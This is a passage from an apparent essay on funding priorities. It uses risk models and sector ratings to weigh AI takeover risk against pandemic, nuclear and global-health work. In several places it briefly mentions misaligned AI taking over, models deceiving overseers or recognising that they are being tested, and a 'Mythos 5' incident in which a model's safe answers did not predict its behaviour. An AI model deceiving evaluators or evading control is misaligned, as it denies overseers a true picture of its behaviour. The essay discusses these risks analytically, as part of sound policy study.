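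Such sums are far more than the field could use soon, since the $1.85 billion that Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026 is less than 0.01% of American GDP. Jones also weighs AI safety against ordinary consumption, so a foundation can't use the model to choose between AI safety and pandemic preparedness.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like this assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering its incentives to harm or help them. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that such a system would leave people unharmed can halve the risk, which lowers Jones's answer to 8.3% of GDP.

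The assumed effectiveness of the spending is harder to correct, because nobody has measured how much risk a given sum would remove. If the spending were a fifth as effective as Jones assumes, the best amount to spend would be zero even at a 1% risk.

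## How AI risk changes the value of reducing other risks

A pandemic project protects the long-term future only if nothing else, such as AI, destroys that future. A funder's view of AI risk therefore affects the value of work on pandemics and nuclear war as well as work on AI. The effect may be small or very large, depending mostly on what the funder expects in later centuries.

### Surviving two risks at once

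Let a be the existential risk from AI this century and b the existential risk from pandemics. If the two are independent, humanity's chance of surviving both is (1 − a) × (1 − b). A project that removes a share f of the pandemic risk raises that chance by

f × b × (1 − a)

The last factor is there because preventing a pandemic makes no difference to long-term survival if AI would have ended humanity's future anyway.

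The $100 million pandemic grant from the break-even example removes 1% of a 1% risk. If the AI risk is 10%, the grant raises the chance of survival by 0.009 percentage points. If the AI risk is 50%, it adds 0.005 points, 44% less.

A high AI risk therefore favors AI work both because AI projects have more risk to remove and because projects that reduce other risks are worth less. At an AI risk of 50%, the AI grant from the same example, which removes 0.5% of the AI risk, looks 25 times as good as the pandemic grant if the funder ignores the overlap, and about 50 times as good if the funder accounts for it. At low estimates of AI risk, the overlap hardly matters, and accounting for it only lowers the AI risk at which the two grants break even from 2% to 1.98%.

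Health economists call this problem competing risks. In *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997) start from the observation that "an individual cannot die twice". Someone likely to die soon of one disease has little reason to guard against another, so controlling the first disease makes protection against the second more worthwhile. The researchers found evidence of this effect in data from the United Nations' childhood immunization program. In the published version, *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (1999), Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin argue that judging a program only by its effect on the target disease may significantly underestimate its benefits.

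In the same way, lowering the AI risk from 50% to 40% would make the pandemic grant a fifth more valuable. The analogy is weaker for behavior, because families decide how to protect their own health and no one makes such decisions for humanity as a whole.

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 783 people to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent threats. On average, the participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats humanity was least likely to survive. If the chances of surviving two threats are 4% and 40%, for example, raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because it makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% rather than 3.2%. The benefit of favoring the deadlier threat is smaller when the risks are less extreme. If the chances of survival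 are 90% and 99%, adding a percentage point to the lower one does only 10% more good than adding a point to the higher one.

The calculation is also different for a donor who counts only people alive today. Suppose a pandemic grant saves people who would otherwise have 40 years to live, and an AI takeover, if it happens, would kill everyone ten years from now. The people saved can expect to live 37 more years if the AI risk is 10%, and 25 more years if it is 50%. Raising the risk from 10% to 50% therefore reduces the grant's value by about a third instead of 44%, because the years before the takeover still count.

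### If the risk never falls

Surviving this century is worth more if humanity can expect to survive many later ones. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses a simple model from Ord to show how much this matters. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and every century carries the same extinction risk, r. The chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − r)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on, which makes the expected value of the future

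v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone removes a share f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival brings the value of this century plus the expected value of the future after it, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

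f × r × v/r = f × v

In this model, halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence whether the risk is 20% or 2%. A higher risk gives the project more danger to remove, but it also shortens the future that the project protects, and the two effects balance exactly.

Pessimism about existential risk lowers a project's value even more when the project's effect is measured in percentage points. Removing one point of risk is worth 0.5v if the risk is 2% per century, but only 0.05v if it is 20%. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) reports Thorstad's practical conclusion that people who think reducing existential risk is very important should stop trying to convince others that the risks are already high.

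A share of v can still be worth a great deal. If 10 billion people are alive throughout a century, it contains a trillion years of human life. Removing a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth about one year of one person's life, and Thorstad points out that lifting a few people out of poverty might be better. But removing a millionth would be worth a million years of life. If that cost $100 million, it would come to $100 per year of life, or $8,000 for an 80-year life, while American agencies value a life at millions of dollars. So the result is a strong objection to claims that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but not to all spending on it.

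Thorstad also changed the model's assumptions to test whether reducing risk could have astronomical value even when risk is high. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, except in the last row, where the cut applies to every century.

| Assumption | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| All centuries are equally valuable | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Value grows in proportion to time | 0.5v | 50v |
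| Value grows with the square of time | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| The cut lasts forever | 0.56v | 56v |

Economic growth raises the value of reducing risk, but much more for optimists about risk than for pessimists. One reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of the paper that Thorstad posted on a forum, objected that a civilization using much more of the sun's energy could be worth a billion times as much per century as ours. If humanity could reach that stage within five centuries, it would have a one-in-three chance of surviving until then even with a 20% risk in each century. The result therefore depends on fairly slow growth as well as constant risk. Thorstad thinks rapid expansion is unlikely, partly because demographers expect the population to shrink.

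If AI risk recurs every century, raising it from 10% to 50% reduces the value of pandemic work by much more than 44%. Suppose pandemics pose a 1% risk in every century and a grant removes a hundredth of this century's pandemic risk. The grant is worth about 0.0008v if AI risk is 10% in every century and about 0.0001v if it is 50%, a fall of 88%. The fall is larger because high AI risk in later centuries also makes humanity less likely to survive to benefit.

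But it isn't clear that AI risk would recur like this. A large asteroid could arrive in any century, whereas humanity may face the risk from building the first superintelligent AI only once.

### If the risk is high now and falls later

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is the best way to combine high present risk with an astronomical value for reducing it. The hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through this period. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilizations would enter such a period when their technology gave them the power to destroy themselves, and that some would learn to limit that power while others would perish.

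Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later century. Surviving this century would then be worth v divided by 0.1%, or 1,000v, where v is the value of one century. Cutting the 20% by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, which is worth 2% of 1,000v, or 20v. The same cut is worth only 0.1v if the risk stays at 20% forever. The lower risk in later centuries therefore makes the same project 200 times as valuable, even though this century's risk is 20% in both cases.

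The risk also no longer cancels out. With one century of danger, the gain is f × r × v divided by the later risk, so a higher risk this century makes reducing it *more* valuable. For a dangerous period of N centuries, Thorstad's formula is

Gain = f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × S

where S is the value of the future once the danger has passed. The next table shows what a tenth off this century's risk is worth if the risk is 20% in each dangerous century.

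| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The period of high risk has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time that remains.

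The hypothesis can dominate the calculation even for a funder who isn't confident in it. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the 20v case and a 90% chance to constant risk should value the cut at 2.09v, and 96% of that comes from the less likely case. Even a 1% chance of the 20v case raises the value to 0.3v, three times what it would be if constant risk were certain. A funder who limits the influence of improbable views on the budget would apply the same limit here.

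#### How surprising would later safety be?

Thorstad considers it a strong claim that risk will fall by orders of magnitude and stay low. A reader of the forum version replied that anyone who thinks risk is high today must already accept something surprising, that it rose suddenly, because humanity could hardly have survived this long if risk had always been so high. The reader argued that after such a rise, a later fall would not be much stranger than centuries of continued danger. They also asked people to imagine waking from cryogenic sleep in the 41st century and consider whether they would expect that world to be as dangerous as this one.

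Another reader pointed out that anyone who woke up then would already have evidence that the danger had passed. Risk could also change rarely and suddenly, or drift at random, and in either case it might well stay high for a long time. These are good reasons not to treat the hypothesis as absurd, but they don't justify a precise probability. The danger comes mainly from technology, so the answer depends on which technologies people develop and how well they can defend themselves.

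*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years. The critique also questions how high people set a constant annual risk. A risk of 0.1% a year, the figure associated with the economist Nicholas Stern, gives humanity about 1,000 more years on average. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this figure is at least ten times too high, which would mean 10,000 years or more. A funder who finds both estimates equally credible should expect about 5,500 years. That average corresponds to a constant annual risk of about 0.018%, which is much closer to Ng's 0.01% than to Stern's 0.1%.

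This raises the value of a project that removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk, but not of one that removes a fixed share of a constant risk, because that project is worth f × v on either estimate.

### Why a skeptic about AI may value pandemic work less

Many people who expect a safer future think AI will provide it. They believe AI systems that reliably do what people want could detect new pathogens, enforce treaties and stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, quotes one supporter of this view who expects the future to be "short and grim" if AI never arrives, most likely because people will kill themselves with synthetic biology.

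A skeptic who thinks transformative AI is not coming therefore has less reason to fear a takeover, but may also lose a main reason to value pandemic and nuclear work enormously. The next table uses invented figures to show how four people would judge a grant that removes a hundredth of this century's 1% pandemic risk.

| Belief | AI risk this century | Total risk in each later century | Value of the grant |
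|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is coming and will be safe | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1v |
| It is dangerous, but survivors will be safe | 20% | 0.1% | 0.08v |
| It is not coming, and pandemic risk stays the same | 0% | 1% | 0.01v |
| It is coming and will be dangerous in every century | 20% | 20.8% | 0.0004v |

The person in the second row, who fears AI, values the pandemic grant eight times as highly as the skeptic in the third row does. That person may still not fund it, because a grant that cost the same and removed 0.5% of the AI risk would be worth about 1v. The skeptic would choose the pandemic grant over the AI grant, but might prefer to spend the money on malaria.

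Thorstad takes much the same view of pandemics in *#18 David Thorstad*, an interview with the bioethicists Pierson and Gibert. Thorstad credits people worried about the long-term future with warning about pandemics before Covid-19, and thinks pandemic prevention is worth doing. But without the claims about existential risk, Thorstad says, its value falls far enough that preventing malaria might do more good.

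A skeptic can also have the opposite reaction. Someone who thinks powerful AI is coming but will be easy to control belongs in the first row, and has the strongest reason of the four to protect humanity until it arrives. So a funder can't tell how someone should value work on other risks just from knowing that they are an AI skeptic.

### Other grounds for expecting safety

A skeptic about AI might still expect humanity to become much safer. In a comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, Carl Shulman lists several ways this could happen, some without advanced AI. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization could protect people from pathogens. Local production could make disruptions easier to recover from, and settlements in space could survive a disaster on Earth. Shulman gives humanity a better-than-even chance of reaching a robust state if civilization survives the next few centuries.

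Better defenses seem most promising for a skeptic worried mainly about pandemics. Clean indoor air, for instance, would help against pathogens nobody has designed yet. If such measures permanently cut the later risk from 1% to 0.1% per century, the skeptic's grant would be worth 0.1v again. But a permanent cut would require defenders to keep up with attackers indefinitely.

Wealth might also bring safety. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner,

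Existential risk = k × C^ε / H^β

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety measures, and k, ε and β are positive constants. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and a catastrophe would cost them more, so it makes sense to put more workers and research into safety. If consumption doesn't raise the risk much faster than safety measures lower it, the risk first rises and then falls toward zero.

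Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments that the future will be safer, but has several doubts. The greatest dangers people fear come from new technology, not consumption, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth, for example, could also deflect them toward it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to let others pay. More generally, Thorstad asks why risk should fall while the technology that supposedly causes it keeps advancing.

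Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad replies that they don't explain how this would reduce risk enough. A united world might value safety more than separate countries do, because it would count everyone's losses. But India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's population, and even for a country with 5%, counting everyone's losses would make existential risk at most twenty times as important. Distant settlements in space could protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at only 1 in 10,000 for the century. Thorstad doubts that colonists on Mars would stop an AI system able to control the Earth.

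These objections do not settle the question, because Thorstad mostly considers wealth, wisdom, settlements and better defenses one at a time, and they could work together. But no one has shown that they would bring the risk down to 0.1% per century, let alone keep it there.

### Can AI provide the safety?

*High risk, low reward* leaves this question open, because Thorstad considers it too large for one paper. In the forum version, Thorstad likewise concludes only that the arguments that don't appeal to AI are too weak.

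Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* (2023), by David Bernard, breaks the AI argument into 18 premises. Several are about present danger and closely follow Carlsmith's. Others, about what happens afterwards, require the AI systems to be able to deal with every other existential risk, block hostile AI, remain aligned indefinitely and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse them. Bernard warns that preventing biological attacks might require more surveillance than people would accept. The remaining premises include moral ones, such as that creating many additional happy lives is good.

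If the 18 premises were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56%. At 50% each, it would be 0.00038%. Bernard gives these figures only as illustrations and acknowledges that the premises are correlated. For example, an AI system able to prevent pandemics would probably also be good at stopping hostile AI. The argument may also not need every premise. A future without digital minds could still be very long and valuable, and if AI turned out to be easy to align, it could make the future safer without having posed a serious risk itself.

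So the true chance could be far higher than 0.56%. Even a 0.56% chance would matter in the 20v example, because 0.56% of 20v is 0.11v, slightly more than the cut is worth under constant risk. Bernard thinks a funder who relies on this argument alone must be comfortable allocating money based on small probabilities of enormous value.

### Does AI make other work useless?

A different argument is about the next few years rather than later centuries. Some people think AI will soon change the world so much that nothing else is worth funding now. Hayley Clatterbuck and other researchers at Rethink Priorities examined three versions of this claim.

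#### Aligned AI will solve other problems

If AI is about to cure malaria and end pandemics, work on them today loses only the benefits it would have had after that point. Suppose safe AI arrives in ten years and immediately ends all pandemic risk, and that this risk would otherwise be spread evenly over the century. A project meant to reduce the risk throughout the century would lose nine tenths of its value, while one that reduced it only in the next ten years would lose nothing. Similarly, a bed net that protects against malaria lasts about three years, so it will probably wear out before AI can replace it.

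Clatterbuck and colleagues also doubt that AI could solve every problem quickly. Inventions still face manufacturing, legal and political obstacles before they help anyone. Effective HIV treatments already exist, for instance, but political changes in the United States have cut funding for them. AI may also help both sides of a conflict. Nobody is trying to preserve malaria, but meat companies could use AI to make factory farming more profitable while their critics use it to develop substitutes.

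The argument can also apply to AI safety. If future systems will be so good at research that people needn't study vaccines today, they may also be better than people at studying alignment. A supporter could answer that some alignment research has to come first, because people need to know which systems they can trust. That reply is convincing for work that makes the first powerful systems trustworthy, but not for all AI safety work.

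#### Misaligned AI will make them moot

The factor 1 − a already accounts for the possibility that a takeover could destroy the benefits of other work, and it comes close to zero only if disaster is almost certain. If the risk is 10%, there is a 90% chance that the benefits survive. Nuclear war could also destroy the benefits of most projects, and few people conclude that everyone should work only on nuclear war. Some AI catastrophes would leave people or animals alive in terrible conditions, so earlier work to protect their interests might still matter.

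However, the 1 − a factor accounts only for AI risk this century. If AI risk is also high in every later century, pandemic work loses far more of its long-term value, as in the last row of the table of four beliefs.

#### Disruption will make present plans obsolete

Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that experts have wrongly predicted radical changes to economies and governments before. This gives funders some reason to doubt that AI will change the world so unpredictably that they should save their money until things settle down. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, nuclear weapons would bring one of three outcomes by the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism, or a single world government. None of them happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional weapons remained important.

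Waiting also risks losing experts, who leave a field when its funding stops and may not be available when a funder wants to start again. The researchers also suggest that if AI is as likely to help a plan as to hurt it, the two possibilities may cancel out. That is true of the plan's expected value, but it doesn't show that a funder should act now, because a funder who can wait may learn whether AI will help or hurt. A funder has more reason to delay a twenty-year program than a grant that will produce results in two years.

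### Undercut or outweighed

Readers of the Rethink Priorities analysis objected that it answered the wrong question. Even if AI doesn't change the value of other work, a funder might still do more good by funding AI work instead. In the terms of this exchange, AI *undercuts* a project if it makes the project less valuable, and *outweighs* it if AI work would do more good.

Suppose a pandemic project would do 100 units of good without AI and 80 with it, while an equally expensive AI project would do 400. AI undercuts the pandemic project's value by a fifth, but this matters little because the AI project would do more good even without that loss. Clatterbuck conceded that undercutting would be unimportant if AI always outweighed other causes and never undercut them, but doubted that this was generally true. The objection is right that a funder must still compare projects, because other work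 can be useful without being the best use of the next dollar.

Another reader suggested a milder rule, under which AI might reduce the value of other work by 50% to 90%. Clatterbuck agreed that AI could considerably reduce the value of many projects, but rejected a general discount because AI can also make projects more valuable.

AI could increase the value of projects that make it harder to buy the ingredients for a biological weapon. At present, the main obstacle for attackers is a lack of knowledge, so restricting the ingredients may help only a little. If AI supplies that knowledge, obtaining the ingredients becomes the main obstacle, and the same restrictions could prevent many more attacks.

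Suppose AI triples the pandemic risk from 1% to 3% and adds a 20% risk of takeover. Under the two-risk formula, a project that removes the same share of pandemic risk as before is then 2.4 times as valuable, because 3 × 0.8 is 2.4. In general, the project gains value this century if AI multiplies the pandemic risk by more than 1/(1 − a), where a is the takeover risk. At a takeover risk of 50%, the pandemic risk would have to more than double.

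Work on other threats can also reduce AI risk directly. The two risks are then not independent, and the formula undervalues that work. *Compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change increasing international tensions, which then set off a race to build AI. If a climate project had a 1% chance of preventing such a race, and the race would raise the risk of takeover by five percentage points, the project would reduce AI risk by 0.05 points in addition to any climate benefits. That is five times the reduction from the $100 million pandemic grant, but a funder who looked only at the existential risk from climate change would miss it.

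## What funders with different views would support

Because AI can raise or lower the value of other work, two donors with the same aims can rate the same grant very differently. Consider four funders who all want to prevent existential and global catastrophes, and who would all give to ordinary charity if it did more good. They disagree only about AI:

- The takeover funder thinks AI takeover is the dominant existential risk and could happen within a decade or two.
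- The amplifier funder expects people to stay in control of AI, but expects AI to make pandemics and wars more likely or more severe.
- The normal-technology funder expects AI to spread slowly, and expects people to control it much as they control other technologies.
- The unsure funder finds all three positions credible and doesn't trust any precise weighting of them.

### AI as normal technology

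Narayanan and Kapoor set out the normal-technology position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor. They reject AI risk probabilities as a guide to policy.

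"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI's effects on society will take decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organizations have to change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train workers differently. Safety concerns also slow adoption. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing.

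Test scores can hide this delay. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, and a lawyer's hardest work requires judgment that is difficult to grade.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep very capable AI systems from gaining power, whereas many alignment researchers assume such systems will become powerful and try to make sure they have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would borrow methods from other kinds of engineering, such as audits, live monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They would give an AI system access only to what its task requires, and make sure people could reverse its actions. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it.

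Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses will mostly want this control, because unreliable AI is expensive. For example, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead in self-driving cars, while Uber sold its program after safety failures. With social media, though, harms are hard to trace to a particular product, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others social media, so they want regulators to gather evidence early.

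"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. It compares this to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. The paper also argues that a dangerously literal-minded system is unlikely ever to be given much responsibility. For example, if a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them to save time, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

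A funder who accepts the essay's argument still has reason to pay for research that tests it. The essay also doesn't cover military AI, so its argument is no reason to worry less about AI in nuclear command.

### The theory after 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restated their argument so that it doesn't depend on slow technical progress. They argue that AI does good or harm when people use it, which gives people many chances to intervene. This would remain true even if AI systems improved themselves, because many limits on their power are external. For example, a better model can't make a clinical trial finish in a week.

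Narayanan (2026) added an important exception the following summer in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers. He defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). His evidence that none had occurred included a comparison of models released over about two years, in which accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. An agent that fails unpredictably 30% of the time on every task is much harder to use than one that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, because a company can limit the second agent to those tasks.

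The economic evidence so far fits the theory. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepted that growth and employment still looked normal, but not that the dangers did. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, conceding that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. This is a large concession, because slow adoption may protect jobs for decades but protect much less against a cyberattack or an AI system acting on its own.

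AI companies are the strongest counterexample to slow adoption. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models made about two years' worth of progress on benchmarks in one year, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speedup. On the simplest reading, the company would have made about 1.2 years' worth of progress without that help. METR attached substantial uncertainty to the estimate, and Anthropic commissioned the work. Although a doubling is far from an explosion, it is movement toward the exception that Narayanan named.

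In a September note about Anthropic's figures, Narayanan argues that delegating tasks to AI is a long way from automating research. He expects people to remain necessary for the work between tasks, which is hard to specify, and thinks this bottleneck helps keep them in control. He also writes that this control could break down with "full" recursive self-improvement.

In July, he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific creativity. Four months later, an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared. He could fairly reply that mathematics is easy to check, and that he expected AI to do best at checkable tasks. But the proof still removes one of his reasons for thinking that humanlike AI is a long way off.

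The Mythos 5 incident is harder to interpret. Evaluators caught the model's behavior in a test and tightened their controls, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But in their argument about the paperclip robot, Narayanan and Kapoor assume that a system unfit for serious responsibility will fail in less serious settings first. Mythos 5's good answers about harm didn't predict how it would act, so a system can pass an easier test and still be unsafe.

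Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three predictions: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far better than people at nearly everything, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. The events of 2026 support the first prediction most and the last one least. A funder who sees AI as a normal technology can therefore still expect slow economic change, but can no longer treat it as good evidence that dangerous AI is far away.

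### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely mainly on resilience, society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. The alternative, which they call nonproliferation, is to restrict who can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licenses or a ban on publishing models that anyone can download.

They think such restrictions would be hard to enforce, because many organizations know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling. Restrictions could also leave everyone dependent on a few models, so that a flaw in one would affect every product built on it. Models also can't always detect misuse, because a request for a persuasive email looks much the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff are better defenses against the thief, and they also work against thieves who don't use AI.

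In their reply to Thompson, they estimate that restrictions could delay wide access to dangerous capabilities by a few months at most. They are fairly relaxed about testing models before release, since that could give defenders time to prepare. They are much more worried about measures that act on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burden companies instead of attackers, or bypass normal lawmaking. They also admit that governments have been bad at resilience, which requires many agencies, companies and local services to act, whereas a president can restrict a company with a single order.

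Restriction and resilience are partly complements, because restriction gives defenders time, and a few months can help a lot if they use them to build resilience. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that in early December, US security agencies and eight technology companies, prompted by recent advances in cryptography, urged a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Every bank and hospital that relies on older encryption will have to replace it, whereas an attacker needs only one working method. Mowshowitz adds that surprises of this kind would be more dangerous if closed American models didn't have a large lead.

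Better-defended computer networks would make a takeover by a misaligned AI harder, but a sufficiently capable system might get through them. Limiting advanced AI to a few licensed companies doesn't help if the dangerous system belongs to one of them. A funder worried about takeover therefore has to care about what happens inside the companies, as well as how many there are.

### Eight kinds of project

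The ratings below are judgments about the next dollar, compared with the other things the same funder could support.

| Project | Takeover funder | Amplifier funder | Normal-technology funder | Unsure funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | High | Medium | Low | Medium to high |
| Model evaluations | High | High | Medium | High |
| AI governance | High | Medium | High or harmful, depending on the rule | Medium |
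| Pandemic defenses | Medium | High | High | High |
| Nuclear risk reduction | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Resilient foods | High at first, then low | High at first, then medium | High at first, then medium | High at first, then medium |
| Present AI harms | Low | Medium | High | Medium |
| Global health | Low | Low | High | Medium |

The value of alignment research varies more between funders than that of any other AI project. If it works, it makes systems less likely to seek power, which is what the takeover funder wants most. It helps the amplifier funder by making models refuse to assist with weapons, but an attacker can often find another model. The normal-technology funder accepts that alignment has made chatbots less harmful but would look elsewhere for the main defense. The unsure funder's rating depends on how much of their budget they would base on an uncertain danger.

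Evaluations would have broader support across the four views because people who disagree can use the same test results. A test might show that a model deceives its overseers, that it can help design a pathogen, or that it fails too often to manage a hospital's records. The normal-technology funder would prefer more tests of AI in ordinary workplaces. The unsure funder would also get evidence about which of the other three views is right, although that evidence is weaker when models recognize that they are being tested.

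Governance is too broad for a single rating. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are useful on every view. Licenses for advanced models may appeal to the takeover funder, but the normal-technology funder thinks they would make AI more dangerous by concentrating it. Narrower rules, such as mandatory screening of DNA orders and limits on the use of AI in nuclear command, are most useful to the amplifier funder.

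Pandemic defenses matter most to the amplifier funder, who expects AI to give more people the ability to attack. The normal-technology funder also rates them highly, but because governments already spend too little on pandemics. Narayanan and Kapoor consider bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and support screening and controls on dangerous materials whether or not the attacker uses AI. For the takeover funder, these defenses remove one weapon a hostile AI system could use, but the system could look for others.

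Work on nuclear risk can keep unreliable AI out of command systems and give leaders more time in a crisis, so the amplifier funder rates it highly. The takeover funder would also value calmer relations between countries that might otherwise race to build AI. Resilient foods do little against a hostile AI system, which would remain a threat even if people had enough to eat. They get a high rating at first only because the field is so small that early money goes far, as the comparison with AI safety showed.

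The normal-technology funder has the strongest reason to work on present harms. Narayanan and Kapoor think inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press matter more than catastrophic misalignment if AI is a normal technology. A legal scholar reviewing their work in Jotwell points out that their argument against restrictions doesn't extend to laws on deepfakes, job losses or environmental damage. The amplifier funder also has some reason to work on present harms, because a society that can't agree on basic facts will handle a pandemic badly.

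Slow diffusion also strengthens the case for global health. If AI takes decades to transform medicine, bed nets and vaccines will be useful for a long time. The takeover funder may agree that they save lives cheaply but still expect to save more lives by preventing a takeover. The ratings for global health also depend on ethics, and would be higher for a donor who counts only people alive today.

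### Projects that keep their value

Some of the best candidates for robust giving are defenses that don't depend on knowing which disease is coming. A good respirator filters out particles regardless of which germ they carry. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light make it harder for airborne diseases to spread indoors. Pathogen-agnostic detection means sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, and looking for anything spreading unusually fast. It can find a new pathogen that tests for known diseases would miss.

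The value of each project depends on different assumptions. Cleaner air would reduce flu and colds every winter, so it would be worth something even to a funder who thinks engineered pandemics are a fantasy. A stockpile of respirators does almost nothing until an emergency, when it could protect the workers who keep power stations and food supplies running. Detection is valuable only if someone acts on the warning. None of the three would do much against a disease that spread mainly through soil or crops, which is one of the fears about mirror bacteria.

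Funders with different views could also support defensive software, because fixing security flaws protects a hospital from criminals, hostile states and misaligned AI alike. Defenders have long used automated tools that find flaws at a scale no human could match, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that Google has added language models to such tools. But finding a thousand flaws in software nobody maintains may help attackers more than defenders, so grants have to pay for fixing them too. Schools, power grids and small government agencies probably need this help more than technology companies do.

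Nationalists can also support resilience. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience is a core part of a competitive national AI strategy. Funders can therefore sometimes find allies among people who want their country to win the AI race and have little interest in slowing it.

Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on giving, emphasizes stability between great powers. Tension between them can make nuclear war more likely, encourage weapons programs and push governments to build AI too quickly, so reducing it helps with several risks. But private donors have little influence over relations between states, and can rarely tell whether a dialogue they funded prevented anything.

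A hypothetical example illustrates the value of this breadth. A stability grant removes 0.1% of each of three risks: AI takeover (3%), pandemics (1%) and nuclear war (0.1%). An alignment grant of the same size removes 0.5% of the takeover risk and doesn't affect the other two.

| Takeover risk | Stability grant removes | Alignment grant removes |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0041 points | 0.015 points |
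| 0.03% | 0.0011 points | 0.00015 points |

If the true takeover risk is a hundredth of the funder's estimate, the stability grant loses about 70% of its value and the alignment grant loses 99%. But if the estimate is right, the alignment grant is almost four times as good as the stability grant.

### What robustness costs

A robust grant can have a lower expected value than a more specialized one. Suppose an alignment grant would do 100 units of good if the takeover funder is right and 2 if not, while an air-cleaning grant would do 20 either way. Someone who thinks the takeover funder has a 50% chance of being right should expect 51 units from the alignment grant, so choosing cleaner air would give up 31. The two grants have equal expected value when that probability is about 18%. Below that, the air-cleaning grant is both more robust and higher in expected value.

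The unsure funder can't name a single probability but might say that it lies between 10% and 40%. Over that range, the expected value of the alignment grant runs from about 12 units to about 41, while cleaner air stays at 20. Being cautious could mean choosing either grant. A funder who wants the highest guaranteed expected value should choose cleaner air. A funder who wants to avoid missing a much better option should choose alignment, because that choice falls short by at most 8 units, while choosing cleaner air could fall short by 21.

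A funder can also make the whole budget robust without making every grant robust. One grant that is valuable if takeover is the main danger and another that is valuable if it isn't may together do more good than two grants that are mediocre in both cases. This is especially likely when each field has a few excellent opportunities and returns fall quickly once those are funded.

Funders still have good reasons to give up some expected value, though not most of it, in exchange for robustness. The 100 units may be an overestimate, and a funder who has to persuade a divided board may be able to keep supporting clean air for ten years but not alignment research.

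### Projects that can do harm

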